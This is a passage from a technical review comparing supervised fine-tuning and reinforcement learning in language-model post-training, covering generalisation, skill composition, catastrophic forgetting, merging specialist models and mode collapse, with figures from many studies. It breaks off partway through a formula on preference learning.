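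These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues tested models from relatively ordinary RL runs and named longer training and better exploration as possible ways past the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to problems the model never solves during training, and presents a way to raise it using a curriculum, or planned order of training problems. The claim that RL can never add a skill is therefore too strong, but a rise in pass@1 is poor evidence that it has added one.

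The distinction may not matter much to a user. Someone who wants one correct answer gains little from a model that finds it once in 256 attempts, especially if they have no automatic way to pick it out.

### Combining skills the model already has

A task can be new because it combines familiar skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate maths skills. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill but still mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Their accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero.

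Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two maths problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, whereas training on separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

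Studies disagree on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to evaluate and invert functions, then practised chains of three to five such problems with RL. When its earlier SFT data included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to the longer ones. Without any chains in the SFT data, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had. One possible explanation is that RL helps only if the model chains the parts correctly at least occasionally.

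Even when RL succeeds, the new skill can be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange them in unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on expressions that nest to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). This may be because the model has to write the first number and operation before it has worked out the value of the rest.

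### Distillation against RL in small models

A stronger model can supply solutions that a small model would not find by itself. Yue and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, one trained by RL, and one trained by SFT on DeepSeek R1's long solutions. The base model overtook the RL-trained model in pass@k at large k, but the distilled model stayed clearly above the base model at every k they tested. Distillation had one advantage in this comparison, because the teacher was a much larger model that had itself been through large-scale RL. The result therefore reflects the value of the teacher's solutions as much as the value of SFT.

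SFT on a stronger model's solutions can work about as well as RL on the trained subject but carry over less well to other tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same maths questions, one with RL and the other with SFT on one correct solution per question from Qwen3-14B. On AIME 2024, the RL version scored 14.2% and the SFT version 13.9%, up from 4.7% for the base model. On general reasoning tasks outside maths, the RL version did better on average.

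Answer format may explain some of that difference. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL version 45.7% and the SFT version 1.1%. Guessing would give roughly 10%, so the SFT version was probably giving answers that the scoring program could not read.

Distillation is therefore the better choice when a small model lacks a method that an available teacher has. RL is better when no such teacher exists, or when the model already finds correct solutions and only needs to find them more often. On-policy distillation may offer the benefits of both if a teacher is available.

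### When the rules change after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the best-known comparison of how well skills carry over. In GeneralPoints, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each number once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In V-IRL, the model followed directions through real city streets. It learned to act with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had text and image versions, and the researchers also varied the card colours and the cities.

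SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of compute in the comparison of rules:

| Change at test time | Input | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | Text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values | Images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Relative directions | Text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Relative directions | Images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
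| Red cards instead of black | Images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Cities other than New York | Images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But RL gained only three or four points on the new card values, which means that much of the gap there comes from SFT making the model worse. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

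RL's gains also depended on how many times a checking program gave the model feedback it could use to revise its answer. With ten rounds of checking, RL raised accuracy on the new card values by 5.99 points, but with one round the gain was only 0.48 points.

The fixed rule in training helps to explain SFT's failure. If every example counts a jack as 10, a model that reads the rule and a model that ignores it can reach the same loss. Both models would also earn the same reward in RL, so RL gave the model no special incentive to learn to read the rule. RL may have done better because it did less to disturb the starting model's habit of reading instructions.

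### How far better SFT data closes the gap

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested the fixed-prompt explanation on GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Varying the instructions during SFT produced strong results on unseen instructions without hurting performance on the original task. If half the GeneralPoints examples count a jack as 10 and the other half count it as 11, a model that ignores the rule gets many examples wrong, so training pushes it towards using the rule.

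Varied prompts were not enough for harder puzzles. For those, the training answers had to include worked reasoning, which helped models with larger Sokoban grids and with five cards instead of four. Models trained with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat the paper's RL baselines. This undermines the claim that SFT can only memorise, but RL still performed better when every training prompt contained the same rule.

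The length of training can also mislead researchers. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long, verified solutions. After one pass over the data, maths had improved a lot, but the gains in programming and science were limited and instruction-following had got worse. With eight passes, scores on many of these other tasks dipped, recovered and ended above the base model's. The kind of solution mattered too:

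| SFT data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same maths without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

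Training a model on long solutions to an arithmetic game improved its programming and science performance more than training it on maths answers without the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models given the same data gained little and mostly wrote longer answers. The training also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

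The methods also differ in how much text they train on. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, RL generated eight answers per question, while SFT initially trained on one correct answer per question. When the researchers enlarged the SFT dataset to match RL's number of correct answers, about 39,000, SFT's general reasoning score came close to RL's. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match RL's total, made the two scores comparable. The wrong answers may have helped because they still contained useful steps.

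The best SFT mixture beat RL on general reasoning, but 90% of its text came from the RL-trained model. SFT can therefore pass on what RL has found, though in this case it could not have replaced the RL run. Hou and colleagues also labelled the solution methods in the data. They found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and that the trained models then used those methods on other tasks. This would explain why SFT benefits from many solutions to each question, since a single solution mostly shows the common methods.

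Gains from RL do not always carry over either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in the same software, using Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. But on MATH, a harder set of problems, GRPO ranked fourth of five methods, and only 0.54 points separated the best from the worst. The methods also differed by less than half a point on three general tests.

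The ranking on GSM8K also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, barely above the starting model's 75.8%. Li ran no RL above 1.5 billion parameters, so did not test whether RL would keep its lead in larger models. Format also affected these scores. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when the scoring program searched its text for the answer, but 10.7% when the program required the exact format.

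SFT on narrow data with one answer per prompt often fails on variants of the task, and RL has usually done better in those conditions. Much of the gap closes when SFT has varied prompts, verified reasoning and as many samples as RL, though those samples may have to come from an RL-trained model. The newest comparisons therefore don't support a general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

### The errors that SFT and GRPO leave behind

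Overall accuracy doesn't show which part of a skill is missing. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) sorted the mistakes on seven kinds of calculation about cause and effect. In a typical problem, market demand might affect both how much people exercise and their sales performance. To find the effect of exercise on sales, the model has to adjust for demand, then choose a formula and put the right probabilities into it.

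The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model a short round of SFT, then continued with different methods on 3,500 questions. GRPO reached 93.5% accuracy and PPO 92.1%, compared with 70.2% for further SFT and 52.4% for DPO. The short first round had reached 51.0%, so DPO added almost nothing. Averaging the paper's error counts over the seven kinds of problem gives:

| Result | After the first SFT | After further SFT | After GRPO |
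|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.4% | 70.1% | 93.3% |
| Mistook the type of problem | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Adjusted for the wrong variables | 17.1% | 19.1% | 3.3% |
| Chose the wrong formula | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Applied the formula wrongly | 0.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Made an arithmetic error | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Repeated itself or wrote something irrelevant | 27.1% | 3.4% | 0% |

Further SFT removed most of the repetition and irrelevant text, but mistakes about which variables to adjust for remained as common as before. GRPO removed most of those mistakes, and the remaining errors were mainly in adjustment and in applying the formula. According to the paper's discussion, misidentifying the task was the main problem in two of the seven calculations, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. But its counts for GRPO show no such errors in those two calculations, where most errors were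 mistakes in applying the formula.

The gap widened when the researchers deleted the sentence that named the quantity to calculate. SFT fell to 39.5%, while GRPO and PPO averaged 89.6%. But RL also depended on varied data. GRPO scored 52.7% on this test when its training data left out questions with nonsense variable names and kept only those with meaningful ones. With the original data but no reward for reasoning format, it scored 65.1%, so small changes in the set-up can have large effects.

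These experiments do not isolate the training method, because DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers and both sides of the DPO pairs, whereas GRPO and PPO used several of the model's own attempts at each question. SFT on a similar number of the model's own correct answers would be a fairer comparison. Even so, the error counts suggest that imitating a few thousand good solutions can teach a model their form but not how to make the hardest decision in them.

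### When to start with demonstrations

RL can start without SFT first if the model sometimes solves the target problems and a program can read its answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero met both conditions, but Chu and colleagues' base model did not. Its long, rambling replies made it impossible to extract answers and rewards, and every RL run on it without prior SFT failed. A small set of demonstrations can make a model's answers readable even if it teaches no new reasoning.

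If the model never succeeds, even after many attempts or on easier versions of the task, the demonstrations need to contain the missing method itself. The two-part chains in *Select and Improve* did this, and RL then extended the method to longer problems. If no person or stronger model can supply solutions, developers can try a curriculum that starts with problems the model sometimes solves.

Too much SFT can make later RL less effective. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model with too much SFT, it kept applying the rule it had learned in training and never recovered its performance on the new rule. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that earlier SFT checkpoints make better starting points. A high score after SFT does not reliably show that a model is ready for RL, according to *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL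 Generalization* (2026). That paper recommends using SFT solutions that take different routes, because they affect which successful attempts RL can find later.

Developers can also combine the methods during training. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that add SFT on the hardest questions, or switch from RL to SFT when the model's success rate falls below a threshold. Another system gives the model the opening of a correct solution, trains on that part with SFT and applies RL to the continuation. If a solution has five steps and the model has an independent 30% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. With the first three steps supplied, it succeeds 9% of the time, which is often enough for RL to work. According to the survey of reasoning SFT, however, software bugs produced some of the reported advantages of combined methods over SFT followed by RL, and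 SFT followed by RL did best once researchers had fixed the bugs.

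## Forgetting earlier abilities and earlier training

Training on a new task can make a model lose abilities from pretraining, such as general knowledge, or behaviour from an earlier stage of post-training, such as refusing harmful requests. Several studies have found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT. Most of them compare SFT on another model's answers with RL on the trained model's own answers, so the training text differs as well as the method.

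### Old skills at the same new-task score

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, science questions and tool use. SFT and RL used the same prompts. Stronger models wrote the SFT answers for maths and science, while RL used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models' earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, programming and instruction-following.

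A model that learns less of the new task may also forget less, so a comparison of single runs could mislead. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings, using overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods. They compared each method's best old-skill scores at each level of new-task accuracy. With RL, old-skill scores stayed nearly unchanged as new-task accuracy rose. SFT lost old skills whenever it reached similar accuracy, and in maths even small gains came with a sharp drop in old-skill scores. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the science task.

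Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown. They then tested it on the other two tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

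| Trained task | SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient, which here gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. SFT on Countdown also reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation from 41.6% to zero, while it was 42.0% after RL.

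### Distance from the base model

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found, regardless of training method, was KL(base‖tuned). It is measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can track it during training without testing old skills.

The researchers did most of this work in a small image network, because they could train it hundreds of times. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were equally accurate. The researchers then trained the network on digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. SFT used an arbitrary correct labelling, such as "0" for every even image and "1" for every odd one, while RL rewarded any correct label.

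Forgetting in the SFT and RL runs followed a single curve when plotted against KL(base‖tuned), and that curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(tuned‖base) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, R² for KL(base‖tuned) was 0.71.

Two controls in the small network tested whether RL protects old skills in some way other than keeping the network close to its starting point. The first was SFT on ideal labels, chosen to be fully correct and as close as possible to the starting network's outputs. Suppose the network gives an even image a probability of 0.16 for each of the five even labels and 0.2 in total for the odd ones. The ideal target drops the odd labels and rescales each even label to 0.2, so KL(tuned‖base) is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Always answering "0" is just as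 accurate, but its divergence is ln(1/0.16), or about 1.83. SFT on the ideal labels forgot less than RL did.

For the second control, the researchers ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and SFT matched RL on both the new task and the old one. These results suggest that RL forgets less because of the solution it reaches, and that SFT can do as well if its data lead to a similar solution. Chen and colleagues ran a related test in language models, using answers saved from a GRPO run as SFT data. The resulting models gained slightly less than those trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more.

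RL tends to find solutions close to the base model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, an idealised policy gradient converges to the policy with the lowest KL(tuned‖base) among those that are always correct. The proof assumes a mathematical condition that neural networks do not generally meet.

Divergence and forgetting are also less closely linked in other experiments. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between them across their models, methods and tasks. Training Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on Countdown produced a KL(base‖tuned) of 70.6 and no forgetting, whereas one SFT run on MMLU produced a KL of only 3.0 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but lowered its scores on other tasks by 14 points. Divergence may help to compare runs on the same task, but these figures rule out a single safe limit for every task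 and model.

It is also unclear why a large shift on one task damages performance on another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, groups of components that together perform a computation, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. RL preserved more of the base model's circuits than SFT did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

### Fresh text or negative examples

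RL trains on the model's own text and also pushes down wrong answers, whereas ordinary SFT does neither. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features with a four-way test on the science task:

| Source of the text | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | SFT: much more forgetting | SimPO: much more forgetting |

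REINFORCE with these weights amounts to rejection sampling from the current model. It behaved like GRPO, although it never penalises an answer. SimPO, which penalises wrong answers, behaved like SFT. Both on-policy methods matched the offline ones in accuracy while diverging less from the base model.

The on-policy half of the test is more convincing because it shows that training can avoid most forgetting without negative examples. The collapse experiments described earlier showed that SimPO can damage a model for reasons specific to that method, so it may not represent other offline methods that use wrong answers.

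### Why a loss that covers every answer forgets more

These results are surprising because the KL directions might lead us to expect RL to forget more than SFT. SFT minimises KL(data‖model), which penalises the model for dropping any answer in the data. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), where the target is the reference model reweighted by reward. This second divergence can be fairly small even when the model concentrates on one group of good answers and neglects others.

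Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this expectation fails. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves on a line. They first used a single bell curve as the model, so it had to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task. When its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective.

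They then gave the model two curves, one already on the old knowledge and one that could move to the new task. For the same gain, SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while RL left the old curve largely intact. But RL also began to forget when the new task was far from the movable curve's starting point. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so this second simulation is probably the better comparison.

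Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the same picture mathematically. Let $\beta$ be the share of the model's probability on old behaviour. If old and new behaviour do not overlap, and the model already represents both correctly, the divergence that SFT minimises on new data is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{model}) = \ln \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

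This is 1.39 when $\beta$ is 0.75, 0.29 when it is 0.25, and zero only when $\beta$ is zero. SFT therefore pushes the model to abandon the old behaviour, even though no example in the data contradicts it. The loss trains the model to cover every answer in the data, but the data doesn't include the old answers.

For RL, the corresponding divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target}) = \beta \ln \frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta) \ln \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

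where $\alpha$ is the share of old behaviour in the target. It is smallest when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, so the model keeps the intended share.

This comparison favours RL from the start because it assumes that RL's target contains the old behaviour and SFT's data do not. The assumption about RL is reasonable when there is a KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without one. The theory also leaves out prompts. In a language model, old and new tasks usually have different prompts, and training on one task can affect the other because both use the same weights.

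*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies shared weights in a simple classifier that outputs one token. In this classifier, even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if they also teach a style specific to the new task, because learning the style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on old tasks. RL avoids this in the idealised version of the model because any wording of the right answer earns the same reward.

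### Selective updates as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks about images, one after another. By the end, its accuracy on each task had fallen from its best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

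They attribute the difference to selective updates. GRPO doesn't update the model on problems it always solves or never solves. SFT still trains the model towards the reference answer on those problems, which could disturb other knowledge for little benefit.

Lai and colleagues describe this explanation as empirically motivated, not proven. Each result comes from a single run, and SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL. SFT also raised accuracy on questions about pathology images from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%. GRPO may therefore have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the model less.

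Chen and colleagues offer their REINFORCE results as evidence against an explanation based on GRPO's advantages. REINFORCE does not compare answers within a group, so it still trains on problems the model always solves, yet it mostly caused little forgetting. Like GRPO, however, it makes no update when every answer is wrong, so the results do not rule out the possibility that skipping those problems protects old skills.

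Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with selective updates, because leaving out problems the model could not solve did not prevent forgetting. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt before training, and SFT used only the correct ones, so the model had already solved every training problem at least once in five attempts. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the average loss on other tasks was still 14.0 points for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 34.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B.

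### Which fixes have support

Training on text the model has recently generated itself is the best-supported way to limit forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data, then trained it on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way did as well as or better than they did with ordinary SFT on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. The method takes less compute than full RL, which needs new answers at every step.

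Self-SFT moved the model far from its starting point, even though it trained on the base model's own correct answers. On MMLU, KL(base‖tuned) for Llama-3.2-1B was 39.3 after Self-SFT, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. One likely reason is that the model learned the particular answers in its small sample and lost track of how often it would have given each one. The failure of Self-SFT therefore does not necessarily conflict with the small-network control, in which the base model's own correct answers are the ideal target.

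Support is more limited for replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. In the theory of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, SFT on data with 10% old examples keeps exactly 10% of the model's probability on old behaviour. Lai and colleagues found that 25% replay reduced average forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model from 4.4 to 2.8 points, while GRPO's average forgetting was 0.4 points. Replay also lowered final average accuracy from 70.5% to 69.9%.

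RL can use replay too. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that InstructGPT's developers added a term for predicting pretraining text to their RL objective, to counter drops in public benchmark scores. In the mixture theory, replay helps RL by making batches more likely to contain old behaviour. If old behaviour makes up 1% of the model's samples, 53% of batches of 64 will contain none. Drawing 5% of samples from old examples cuts this to 2%.

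Mild SFT, with a low learning rate or few passes over the data, reduces forgetting but can limit learning. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate of Self-SFT to a tenth, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral model on general instructions. Raising the learning rate tenfold slightly reduced the model's safety score and greatly reduced its helpfulness. Mild SFT worked well in the Qwen3-0.6B study described earlier, so it is sensible to try first when the new task needs only a small change.

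There is less evidence that a KL penalty reduces forgetting. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, removing it from GRPO barely changed average task accuracy. Most of Chen and colleagues' models also forgot no more without it, with the main exception being Llama on IFEval. However, Lai and colleagues had to restart their runs without the penalty several times, so it may still help keep training stable.

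### When one stage undoes another

Post-training often alternates between SFT and RL, so each stage can weaken what the model learned in the previous one. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this both for SFT followed by RL and for RL followed by SFT.

If SFT has matched its training data exactly, its loss is as low as possible, so RL can only raise it or leave it unchanged. In the earlier example where half the demonstrators answer "yes", a perfect SFT model also answers "yes" half the time and has a loss of 0.69. If RL makes the model answer "yes" 90% of the time, the loss rises to 1.20. But if "yes" is correct, the model has become more accurate, so a higher SFT loss does not necessarily mean that the model has lost anything useful.

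For the opposite order, SFT after RL, the proof assumes that RL has reached a local maximum of the reward and that any nearby change to the model lowers the reward at some minimum rate. If SFT then changes the model at all, the reward has to fall. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and a developer who stops RL before it reaches a maximum may not see the same drop in reward.

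A weaker result in the same paper is more useful in practice. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and KL(after SFT‖before SFT) is at most $B$, SFT can change the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2B}$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, accuracy can change by at most one percentage point when $B$ is 0.0002, and by at most ten when $B$ is 0.02. This supports keeping the KL small when SFT follows RL.

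Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose immediately and ended above the base model's. When SFT followed RL, accuracy ended at 67.2%, below the base model's 69.5%, even though the scoring allowed for differences in format. The paper gives no accuracy for SFT applied directly to the base model, so either a poor SFT set-up or a conflict with RL could explain the drop.

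### Training specialists separately and merging them

Similar problems arise when a model learns several domains. Skills can conflict within a single RL run, as described earlier, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) warns that training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order. Its developers instead trained a separate expert for each domain, then merged the experts into one student model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the expert for each prompt's domain corrects the student's answer. The student therefore practises all the domains in the same run instead of in sequence.

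The number of teachers varies widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an expert in reasoning and agent tasks with one in helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) merges seven specialists without task rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* also merges its twelve specialists without rewards, so the student is meant only to match its teachers, not surpass them. Other developers still train in sequence. Lambert and Timbers describe GLM-5 as trained with RL first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use, with distillation between stages.

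Developers can also merge specialists by averaging their weights or by running SFT on their answers. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that these methods often cause a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared the options with six specialists that had branched from one 35-billion-parameter model. The specialists scored an average of 3.6 points above that model in their own domains. The methods recovered these shares of the gain:

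| Merging method | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Distillation on the specialists' answers | 24.2% |
| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best method of merging weights | 42.3% |
| Best earlier variant of on-policy distillation | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97.0% |

The two basic forms of distillation differ mainly in which model wrote the answers. The on-policy version recovered only about six percentage points more of the gain than the other, and it lowered the score on agent tasks from 72.9 to 69.3. On-policy text was therefore not enough by itself to combine these specialists or to preserve the student's existing abilities.

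The full recipe starts the student from an average of the original model's and the specialists' weights. This brings its likely next tokens closer to its teachers', so it can learn more easily from their corrections. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges the weights before distillation. Liang and colleagues then train mainly on prompts that a specialist solves and the original model does not, and count each specialist equally however long its answers are. To limit forgetting, they add a frozen copy of the averaged model as another teacher, on prompts that the original model already handled well. They finish with a short stage that targets any domain that still lags.

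Liang and colleagues used specialists that had gone through large-scale SFT before RL and had moved far from the shared model. They note that most earlier studies used specialists trained by RL alone, which tend to stay closer to the shared model. With RL-only specialists, averaging the weights or running well-tuned SFT could recover most of the gains.

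## How each method causes mode collapse

A model can keep its scores on old tasks and still lose many of its ways of answering them. Benchmarks seldom reveal this loss because most take one answer per question. Users may miss it too. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview, the training that causes it often improves each individual answer, and the lost variety is noticeable only across many outputs.

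### How researchers measure variety

One measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers sampled for the same prompt coincide:

$$C = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, then $C$ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The effective number of answers is $1/C$, which is about 2.6 here. This number is three when the three answers are equally likely and one when the model always gives the same answer.

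In the earlier example of a KL-regularised optimum, a reward for the first answer changed these probabilities to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. This raised the collision probability to 0.78 and cut the effective number to about 1.3. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision probability by that of the population it should match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the population.

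Two stories or essays almost never match word for word, so researchers measure how similar they are. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of answers. Two answers count as 2 if their similarity is 0, as about 1.2 if it is 0.9, and as 1 if they are identical.

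A model's outputs can vary in wording but not in meaning, as when it tells the same story sixteen times in different words. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports this pattern in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On a story-writing task, a score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording score is calculated across all the outputs together, so phrases that a base model repeats within a single story also lower it.

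Embedding distance can also miss differences between answers. "The tax is fair" and "The tax is unfair" share most of their words but contradict each other, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On questions about contested topics, the reasoning model's answers had become similar by embedding distance, but on balance they still contradicted each other. The researchers could not tell whether the model was sampling several real positions or was inconsistent.

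### The early case against RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. It compared the base GPT-3 model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

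*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the behaviour was hard to disrupt. When the middle of an answer was changed, the model often still ended with almost the same final sentence. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, made little difference at 1.4 and soon produced nonsense at 1.9.

The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction at the top of the post but left the observations unchanged. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up by other researchers, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Their tests found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model, and RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than base models. A commenter on the follow-up disputes the ranking because, in their experience of reading samples,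 the later text-davinci-003 seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002.

The correction removed the best-known evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse, but it did not rule out human preferences as a cause. SFT on highly rated samples resembles rejection sampling with people as the judges, so their preferences still determine which answers the model learns from.

### How a 55 to 45 preference becomes 88 to 12

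There is a mathematical reason to expect RLHF and DPO to reduce variety. Suppose a reference model gives two answers equal probability, and 55% of raters prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The KL-regularised optimum derived earlier divides the gap by the penalty strength $\beta$ and then exponentiates it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the result for two answers as

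$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

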